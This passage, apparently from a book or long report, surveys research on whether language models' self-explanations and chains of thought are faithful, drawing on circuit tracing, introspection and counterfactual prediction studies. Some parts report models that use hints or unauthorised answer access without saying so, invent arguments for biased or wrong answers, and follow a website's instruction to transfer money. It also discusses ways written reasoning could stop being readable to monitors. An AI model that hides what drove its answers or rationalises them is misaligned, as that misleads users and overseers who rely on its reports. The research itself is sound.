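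All of these models are far from the frontier. Steerling solved 8.5% of the short programming problems in HumanEval, a standard test that the best commercial models had largely mastered by 2024. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about 130 times as many as Steerling's. Madsen and colleagues think their results make an interpretable frontier model feasible. The falling share of parameters supports their view on the resources required. It is less clear that a list made up mostly of subjects would explain much about a model that plans and reasons over many steps. They expect future lists to be larger and to adapt.

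Nearly all measurements of Steerling-8B's explanations still come from Guide Labs, so there is little independent evidence. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes how an outside developer ran the model on a small desktop computer, which shows that people outside the company can inspect it. Because the model is public, other researchers could check the most important claim by changing one labelled concept at a time and having people judge whether the text changes as the label implies.

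## Claude's account of how it adds two numbers

Most language models have no readable last step like Steerling-8B's, so people who want a model's reasons usually ask it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared one such reply with the computation behind the answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Asked how it got that, it replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". Schools teach this method, but Claude seems to have used a different one.

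### Two routes to 95

Claude worked out the rough size of the sum and its last digit separately. On one path, a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gave a sum near 92. On the other, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gave a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The last-digit path works like a memorised addition table. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, show why the network needs one. Roughly speaking, a unit in the network switches on when the total of its inputs is positive. Suppose a single unit had to switch on for every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. Call its input from the first number p and its input from the second number q. Whatever values p and q take,

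$$[p(1)+q(4)]+[p(2)+q(3)]=[p(1)+q(3)]+[p(2)+q(4)]$$

For the unit to switch on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left must be positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive too, so the unit also switches on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step that responds to particular pairs, such as a 6 and a 9, before it can group pairs with the same result.

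### Finding the paths and testing them

The researchers found these paths with a method they call circuit tracing. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so they trained a second network to reproduce much of what Claude computes, using 30 million units, called features, that mix concepts less. Only about 235 features are active at a typical word. The researchers named each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They could label addition features more exactly because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot which ones activated each feature.

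A program then drew an attribution graph, a diagram for a single answer that shows how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the final word. The researchers cut the graph down to its most influential parts and grouped similar features by hand.

The second network is an imitation, like the one behind Microsoft's dashboard, so it could reach the same outputs by a different route. The researchers therefore tested the graph on Claude itself. When they set each feature for "ends in 6" to the negative of its usual value, Claude confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. Doing the same to the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, rather than the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact figures.

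Neither answer rules out carrying, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also carry a one. The better evidence against carrying is that the features for "the sum is near 92" stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the last-digit features, whereas someone who carries can't settle the tens until they have added the ones. Suppressing the rough-size features also did not disturb the last-digit path.

Claude also used the same table entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. In a list of academic references, it gave the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960, as 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, Claude wrote 1998.

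### What the tracing leaves out

Even the largest imitation of Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The graphs show the missing part as "error nodes", which influence the answer but are unexplained. The method also doesn't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words at each step. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), so a lender could not attach an explanation like that to every decision.

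The part of the computation that nobody traced could therefore include a carry. Work on other models doesn't settle the question. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), Dalton could tell from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, whether a column in a long sum received a carry. But when Dalton altered the activations to add or remove a carry, the answer rarely changed as it should have. One method worked in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and another never worked, so Dalton could not show that the model used the carry information in its activations. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models have separate groups of neurons for the digits in different positions, which looks more like column addition than Claude's rough estimates do.

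Dalton calls the evidence from Claude suggestive but not definitive, which seems fair. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic does not release the model. They can trace circuits in open models with the software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since built their own versions of this software.

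On the evidence so far, Claude's reply was partly right. Claude did combine the 6 and the 9, but the paths the researchers found do not include carrying or a separate addition of the tens.

### Why the explanation can differ from the calculation

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Claude having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted Claude's weights until its sums came out right, and any method that achieved this would do. Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying the one.

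The explanation is also a separate computation. When the user asks for it, "95" is already part of the conversation, and Claude produces a reply by predicting one word after another from everything written so far. A description of the school method fits the question and the answer, and would fit just as well if the 95 had come from a calculator. The computation that produces the explanation doesn't have to use the features that produced the sum.

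Likewise, suppose a language model refused a woman a loan because she applied at one in the morning. If asked why, it would probably cite her card debts, because texts about refused loans rarely mention the time of day.

### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), a Microsoft researcher, argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that replies like Claude's do not explain the model. An explanation of a mechanism must draw on facts about it, such as its training data, its adjustable numbers or its activations. SHAP scores do this, because a program calculates them by running the model. A chatbot asked for its reasons runs again and writes more text. If it has no access to facts about the earlier run, the new text cannot reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single message makes no difference. Sarkar calls these replies "exoplanations"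 because they come from outside the process they seem to explain.

Exoplanations can still be useful. Sarkar gives the example of someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula and needs to know what the formula does, not how the model came up with it. Similarly, carrying the one correctly shows that 36 + 59 is 95, in a way a child could check, but it is wrong as an account of how Claude got the answer. Sarkar wants chatbots to warn users that they cannot explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer.

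That would be enough for a sum, but a rejected borrower needs to know how the decision was made. She can't tell from good arguments for refusing people with heavy debts whether debt was the reason in her case, and the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

### Can a model use its earlier states?

Sarkar's conclusion is conditional, and language models do have some access to their earlier activations. As a model writes, it keeps intermediate results for every earlier word, and its attention layers use these results to choose the next word. Some of what Claude computed just before it wrote "95" is therefore still available when it writes the explanation. The explanation could in principle use that earlier computation, but someone has to show that it does.

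Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) showed in *Latent Introspection* that a model's reply can depend on earlier states that left no trace in the text. They added a pattern for a concept, such as death or truth, to the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a fixed opening exchange. Then they removed the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% with the injection and 0.2% without it. When they also included a text about how such detection might work, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%. The words were the same with and without the injection, so the difference must have come from the stored results of processing the opening exchange.

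Some of this may be general confusion, because the injections also shifted the model's answers to unrelated trick questions by up to 25.8 percentage points. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept in about 20% of trials at best. Noticing a foreign pattern is also much less than explaining an answer.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) came closer to explanation in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to report whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if they removed a hint. They then copied activations from one question into another at many points in the network. The copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. In a version of the model trained without a penalty for changing its original answers, the correlation was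 0.53.

An explanation can use some of the same internal mechanisms as the answer it describes, at least after special training. But each request for an explanation repeated the original question, so the model may have processed the question again instead of using anything left over from its first answer. These results are enough to reject Sarkar's claim of impossibility, though they don't show that an ordinary chatbot's explanation is connected in any way to the computation it describes.

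### What evidence would show a connection?

Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that we cannot find the connection by reading an explanation that leaves out a known cause. The text would look the same whether the computation that produced it did not use the cause or used it without naming it.

Eftekharizadeh gave small open models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert. In three models, the sentence raised the share of answers that matched the expert's by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models then had to complete a sentence explaining their choice, they rarely mentioned the expert.

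The experiment tested three kinds of evidence that researchers often use to show that a network relies on something. Each looked promising until Eftekharizadeh compared it with a control.

One test looked for a small set of network components that carried the expert's influence into the explanation. The best set had 1.85 times the effect of similar components picked at random, below the minimum of two times that Eftekharizadeh had set. Another test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the predicted wording by 0.194 on the scale used. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of what they represented.

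The main test began by finding the pattern in the activations that encoded the expert's choice. The pattern was easy to find and accounted for 94% to 97% of the relevant differences in new questions. Eftekharizadeh then erased it, or swapped it for the pattern of another option, and measured how much the wording of the explanation changed. A score of 100% would mean the edit had the same effect as rewriting the expert's sentence.

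| Model | Rise in answers matching the expert | Explanations that mention the expert | Largest effect of editing the pattern | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68 points | 1.8% | None detected | Nothing to interpret |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 points | 0.4% | 0.28% | A control pattern had most of the same effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 points | 6.4% | 0.01% | Negligible |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30 points | 1.8% or less | 0.05% | The edit was larger than in the controls |

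The result for Llama-3.2-3B would have passed an ordinary check, because the edit had a larger effect than a similar random pattern. But Eftekharizadeh also built a pattern by the same procedure after scrambling the record of which option the expert had named, and that pattern produced 61% to 76% of the effect. Llama-3.2-1B did pass when Eftekharizadeh swapped the pattern instead of erasing it, but the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one, which could account for the difference.

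Eftekharizadeh concludes only that a connection is "not established", and the tests could easily have missed one. They involved editing a single position, in the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to read. In at least three of the four models this was layer 2 or 3, probably too early to hold the reasons for a decision. The models also had to defend the expert's option on questions where they would have chosen something else.

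Even with a positive result, the explanations could have been unfaithful. A model could argue for an option more or less confidently because of the expert's sentence, yet still credit the option's merits in its explanation.

The addition case has the same gap, because the graph traces how Claude reached its answer, 95, but not how it wrote its explanation. The graph shows that the explanation was probably wrong, but not that Claude ignored the earlier computation when writing it. To test this, researchers could alter the "ends in 6" features during the sum, keep "95" in the conversation, and check whether the explanation changes more than it does after an unrelated edit of the same size.

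### Shoppers and stockings

People also get their own reasons wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation rely on common ideas about why anyone would prefer one pair of stockings, rather than observing their own reasoning. Outsiders who hear about the situation tend to guess the same reasons.

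Claude's reply is also what an outsider would have guessed. But common ideas about shoppers are at least about people, and they are often right. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper and says they carried the one is usually telling the truth. Claude learned in training to give the same description, but its network adds in another way.

Researchers with access to a language model's activations can return the model to the same state and change a single thing, as often as they like. Nisbett and Wilson could compare groups of shoppers, but they couldn't do this with an individual shopper.

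## Scoring self-explanations by how well they predict the model

People who use a language model through a chat window cannot restore its activations, but they can test its self-explanation with a counterfactual. If the model gives a patient's age as its reason for predicting heart disease, they can ask it about a younger patient with the same symptoms.

Much of the doubt about self-explanations goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a remark such as "I think the answer is (A)" could change a model's answer without appearing in its stated reasoning. Newer models increasingly resist such remarks, so the test has little left to measure. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask more generally whether an explanation helps an outsider predict what the model will do on similar questions.

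### Guessing the answer to a changed question

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven tasks, each with two possible answers. In six tasks, the models read a description based on a table of records and predicted heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would quit, whether someone earned over $50,000, or whether a bank customer would open a fixed-term deposit. In the seventh, they chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill.

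In the employee task, for example, a model predicts whether a woman will leave her job soon and explains why. The researchers then pick a second employee from the same data who differs from her in one or two features. Another language model, the predictor, sees both descriptions and the first answer, and guesses what the tested model will answer about the second employee. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The tested model then answers the question about the second employee, which shows whether the guesses were right. The full test used five predictors and 1,000 pairs of questions for each task.

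Picking the second case from existing data avoids inventing people who couldn't exist. An earlier method, which changed one feature at a time, produced a cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. Clarify's made-up applicants had the same problem.

The study's measure is the normalised gain. If A is the share of correct guesses,

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

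Suppose predictors guess correctly 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. They gained 9 points out of a possible 30, so the explanations closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. This is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 12 guesses in every hundred and spoiled three. A gain of zero means the explanations didn't help overall, and a negative gain means they made the guesses worse.

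### How much the explanations helped

For each of the 18 models, explanations improved the predictors' guesses on average, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% after normalising. The table gives the smallest and largest model tested in each family. Its last column is the share of cases in which all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalised gain | All predictors wrong |
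|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
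| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models explain themselves badly, but beyond a modest size, larger models are not consistently better. The gain rose with each increase in model size in the Qwen 3 family. However, Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the best result, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%). Letting a model reason for longer before answering made little difference.

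A model can also explain bad judgements well. Gemma 3 27B was right about half the time on the six tasks with known answers, no better than chance, yet its explanations were among the most informative.

The task mattered more than the model. Averaged over all the models, the gain was 42.8% for the diabetes task and 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions on the car dilemmas worse, with a gain of −30.4%.

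The size of the gain also depends on which model is predicting. Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4% of the time without an explanation, more often than Qwen 3 32B was with one (76.9%). Stronger predictors therefore had less room to improve. All five predictors also tended to expect the answer to change when it didn't. When the answer stayed the same, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% with one. Mayne and colleagues count this reduction as a benefit of explanations. But a predictor could avoid the error entirely by always guessing "no change", so some of the gain may have little to do with the information in the explanations.

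People might use explanations differently than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with human readers and AI judges. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help, no matter which model wrote it, by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

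| Family (top three models) | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain. So an explanation helps a predictor mostly by giving a reasonable account of why anyone would choose that answer, much as outsiders could guess the reasons shoppers gave in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment.

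The remainder is small, but it appeared in every family, and one case shows where it can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had only just joined, while Claude's stressed low pay in an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. A second employee had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed a model's second answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

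Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on information about itself that outsiders lack. A more modest reading is that GPT-5.2 gives a lot of weight to time in the job, both when it judges employees and when it writes about them, a pattern that an outsider could learn by observing the model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Would this change your answer?* that supports this second reading. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model learned from data about itself and, in a separate run, from the same kind of data about the other. The other model predicted each model's behaviour as well as that model did itself, so there was no sign of privileged access. The tasks differ, so this doesn't refute the earlier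 finding, but it suggests that the advantage could disappear once the other model has seen enough examples.

### When every predictor guesses wrong

After reading the explanation, all five predictors guessed wrong in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. That label is somewhat harsh, since the predictors might also have been wrong without the explanation, and any predictor will sometimes be wrong about a model that answers inconsistently.

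In one dilemma, a car could go straight, killing the four men inside it, or swerve, killing four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to go straight, explaining that a car should not actively steer into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, both models chose to swerve, contradicting that explanation.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned more than $50,000. It gave her job as the main reason and didn't mention her race or marital status. For a Black, divorced woman with the same job, it predicted the opposite. Race and marital status changed together, so it isn't clear which one mattered, but American law forbids lenders to hold either against an applicant.

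Such cases were not typical. In the income task, changing race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common, but changing education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts, rather than hiding prejudice. As they acknowledge, an average like this gives no assurance about any one refusal, so a rejected borrower can't rely on it to judge the explanation they were given.

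### Is prediction the right test?

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, calls self-explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful". It argues that the usual tests, which delete or change part of the input, cannot settle whether language models' self-explanations are faithful. Those tests rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified earlier.

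The first assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Language models fit this assumption poorly because one model can give different answers, and different reasons, when asked the same question twice. The second is that a model decides similar cases similarly only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the reason under test. The third is that each part of the input contributes separately. A language model may still call a review negative after someone has deleted every emotional word, because it relies on what it learned in training.

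These objections weaken Mayne and colleagues' test less than they weaken tests that delete words. The researchers asked two of the models the same questions repeatedly to measure the effect of inconsistent answers. A perfect predictor, which always guessed the model's most frequent answer, would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. Three wordings of the instructions gave similar gains, between 26.3% and 29.9%. The test also allows two features to change together, so it does not assume that each feature acts alone.

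A harder problem is that an explanation can predict behaviour without describing the mechanism. Claude's claim to have carried the one, for example, correctly predicts its answers to similar sums. This is more likely when the changed cases come from existing data. Suppose the imaginary lender's model uses the hour of application, and most of its indebted customers apply after midnight. Many pairs of real applicants will then differ in both debt and hour, so a letter that gives debt as the reason will predict most of the lender's decisions. Only the rarer pairs that differ in just one of the two would show that the letter is wrong.

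The normalised gain is therefore good evidence about which facts change an answer, but weak evidence about how the network computes it. Knowing which facts matter may be enough for a customer like CK, since the Court of Justice suggested telling her how different data would have changed the result. It is not enough for a developer who wants to know whether a model would behave differently in an untested situation.

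Herrewijnen and colleagues would judge explanations by whether people can act on them. For instance, a model could translate the output of a technical method into plain language, or give a doctor the evidence for and against a diagnosis and leave the decision to her. Researchers would measure whether people made better or faster decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls this quality utility and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

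Herrewijnen and colleagues call usefulness a complement to faithfulness, and they write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A test of usefulness couldn't replace a test of faithfulness, since even Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlighting would pass it. Someone would still have to test faithfulness first, and the prediction test does that better than the tests Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise.

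### Training models to give better reasons

Training a model to explain itself is difficult because nobody has a set of true explanations for it to learn from. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built a substitute by erasing words. If a model had labelled "I hate waking up early" as negative, they blanked out one word at a time and measured how far the probability of "negative" fell. They treated the word whose removal caused the largest fall, here "hate", as the correct explanation. They made 50,000 such examples for each task and style of explanation, and trained two versions of Tulu-2, an open model, on them.

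The researchers scored each explanation by making the edit it implied and checking whether the model's answer flipped. For tweets, the share of one-word explanations that passed rose from 14.0% to 25.5% in the larger model. When the model instead had to change a word so that its answer would flip, the share rose from 30.3% to 59.5%. Training on the correct labels for the tweets, without explanations, did not produce a similar improvement.

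The 25.5% pass rate should be judged against that of the training examples, which passed only 30.4% of the time. Many tweets stay negative after losing their most negative word, so an explanation can accurately identify the most important word and still fail. Herrewijnen and colleagues object to this kind of flaw.

Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. A model that had learned to name the key word in tweets scored 7.2 points higher on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 4.4 points higher on sorting news by topic. Models trained instead to blank out or replace the word struggled on new tasks. On the same task, though, training in one style tended to help with the others.

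Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models with rewards instead of examples. They inserted a word or a remark into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says the motive was to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is inserted before "stays late", the model might answer that the motive was to take credit. The model gets a reward if its explanation mentions "secretly" when the word changed the answer, or leaves it out when it didn't. Mentioning every insertion earns no extra reward, because half of the insertions had no effect.

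Before training, the words that changed an answer had almost no correlation with the words the explanation mentioned. After training, the correlation was 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The improvement also carried over to question sets the models had not trained on. It carried over much less well from inserted words to inserted opinions, such as a teacher's view of the right answer. Llama's correlation there was 0.18, and Qwen showed no comparable effect.

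Cheah and colleagues also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but when explaining an answer in their own words, they often still wrote that the word made no difference, so detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills.

The researchers based the reward on a list of the insertions that mattered to the untrained model's answers, and they did not update the list during training. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model's answers shifting to fit the list, rather than from better explanations.

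In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) treat that possibility as an option, since a mismatch between words and behaviour disappears if either one changes. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to state its rules for refusing requests, such as those that encourage discrimination, and then rewarded agreement between the rules and its responses. When they trained the rules to fit the behaviour, the normalised gain rose from −9% to 81%. When they trained the behaviour to fit the rules, the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the normalised gain was −29% because the rules remained vague. A model can also earn the reward with a rule like "be safe", which hardly any response contradicts. The researchers prevented this partly by requiring each rule to state what the model would refuse, what it would provide, and under what conditions.

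The gains look smaller when nobody knows in advance which facts might matter. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) improved results by 35 points on questions with planted hints but by only two on ordinary test questions.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for causes in real conversations instead. In one, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They trained models on thousands of investigations like this one. The models got better at answering yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. Those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because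 their confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong.

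## Reasoning written before the answer, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra

When a language model gives its reasons after an answer, it can write any explanation that fits the answer. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, and that text becomes part of its input, so it can change the answer. Two early examples, from early 2025, are Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

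### How the text becomes part of the calculation

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives an example in which a user asks for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model tries 5 and 5, writes that the product is 25, and moves on to 3 and 7, which fit. The failed attempt stays in the text, so the model can use it when picking the next pair. Claude's remark about carrying the one came after its answer, 95, and could not have affected it.

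A model may have to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network passes its results from lower layers to higher ones. They can return to the lower layers only as a written word, which the model reads when it starts on the next word. If a calculation has more consecutive steps than the network has layers, it has to go through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

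Developers train a chatbot's replies, including its explanations of itself, to please the people who read them, but they train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company has tried not to grade the reasoning that comes before the answer, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there.

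A chain of thought is therefore more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards. But the model can still do part of the work in its activations and leave it out of the text, and on an easy question it may settle the answer before writing anything. Researchers can check for this by editing the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same despite all these edits, it probably didn't depend on the written reasoning. Faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single percentage can't describe how faithful a model's reasoning is.

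### Using a hint without mentioning it

In April 2025 Anthropic published a test of what models leave out of their written reasoning. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were right and some were wrong. The researchers attributed the answer to a Stanford professor in one hint, hid it in made-up data about the question in another, and in a third told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. When a model had used the hint, they checked whether it acknowledged this in its chain of thought.

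Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The texts that omitted the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, hoping that it would rely more on its reasoning and so mention more of the hints it used. The share it mentioned rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They often made up an argument that the wrong answer was right.

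Anthropic acknowledges that hints like these don't normally appear in questions. The questions were also easy enough to answer without written reasoning, and on a harder task a model might have to show what it relied on.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions in which the correct answer to one was yes and to the other no, and collected ten responses to each question.

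One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might well persuade someone who saw it alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased toward answering no and produced an argument to fit.

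The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model had to get one question right at least 50 percentage points more often than the other. Across all similar questions, it had to favour yes or no by at least five percentage points. And its wrong answers on the pair had to match the answer it favoured.

| Measure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
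| Mentioned a hint it had used | 25% | 39% |
| Same, for hints such as unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |
| Unfaithful pairs among ordinary questions | 0.04% | 0.37% |

Claude's 0.04% amounts to two pairs. With extended reasoning switched off, its rate was 1.84%, and the worst model, GPT-4o mini, reached 13%. When the researchers let Claude write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 1,024, its rate rose slightly, because it invented grounds for answering some questions it had previously declined.

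It isn't certain that the bias came before the argument. The order of the names in a question might make the model recall different facts, and those facts might then lead to different answers. But Arcuschin and colleagues could partly detect the bias in a model's activations before the reasoning began, which favours their interpretation that the bias came first.

### Why the two results are so far apart

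The percentages have different denominators. Anthropic counted only the cases in which a model had used the hint, and Claude left it out in 75% of those. Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including those where no bias was at work. Suppose a hidden bias decides one pair in a thousand and the model never mentions it. Anthropic's method would give a failure rate of 100%, while Arcuschin and colleagues' method would give 0.1%.

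The three conditions also exclude weaker effects. For example, if a model always gets one question right but a bias makes it get the reverse question wrong three times in ten, the gap is too small to count.

Some hidden causes never produce a contradiction. Suppose someone asks the imaginary lender's model whether a midnight applicant is a greater risk than a noon applicant, and then whether the noon applicant is the greater risk. If the model judges risk by the hour of the application, it will answer yes and then no. Those answers are consistent, even if its reasoning mentions only card debts. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it.

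Their low rates are encouraging about one kind of failure, at least in the better models. The hint experiment is more relevant to someone who has been refused a loan, because it shows how often the reasoning omits something known to have changed the answer.

### The case for protecting readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, accept that a chain of thought is incomplete but argue that it is still worth reading. Models that misbehave often write down what they are doing, as in "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". That sentence alerts a reader to the problem and explains why the model acted, which the transfer alone would not do.

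They distinguish between needing to write and tending to write. A model needs to write out its reasoning when a task takes more consecutive steps than its layers can perform. On easier tasks it may still do so, but only out of habit, which further training could weaken. A decision based on 20 facts about a borrower is probably easy in this sense. If so, a model would write out its reasoning for a loan refusal only out of habit, whereas it would need to write out the steps of a long mathematical proof.

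Korbak and colleagues describe four ways in which developers could lose readable reasoning:

- Much more training that rewards only correct answers could let the text drift away from ordinary English.
- Grading the text itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, could teach the model to write what graders like.
- Grading only the final answers could have a similar effect, because the same network writes both.
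- New designs could let models do more of their reasoning in activations, without words.

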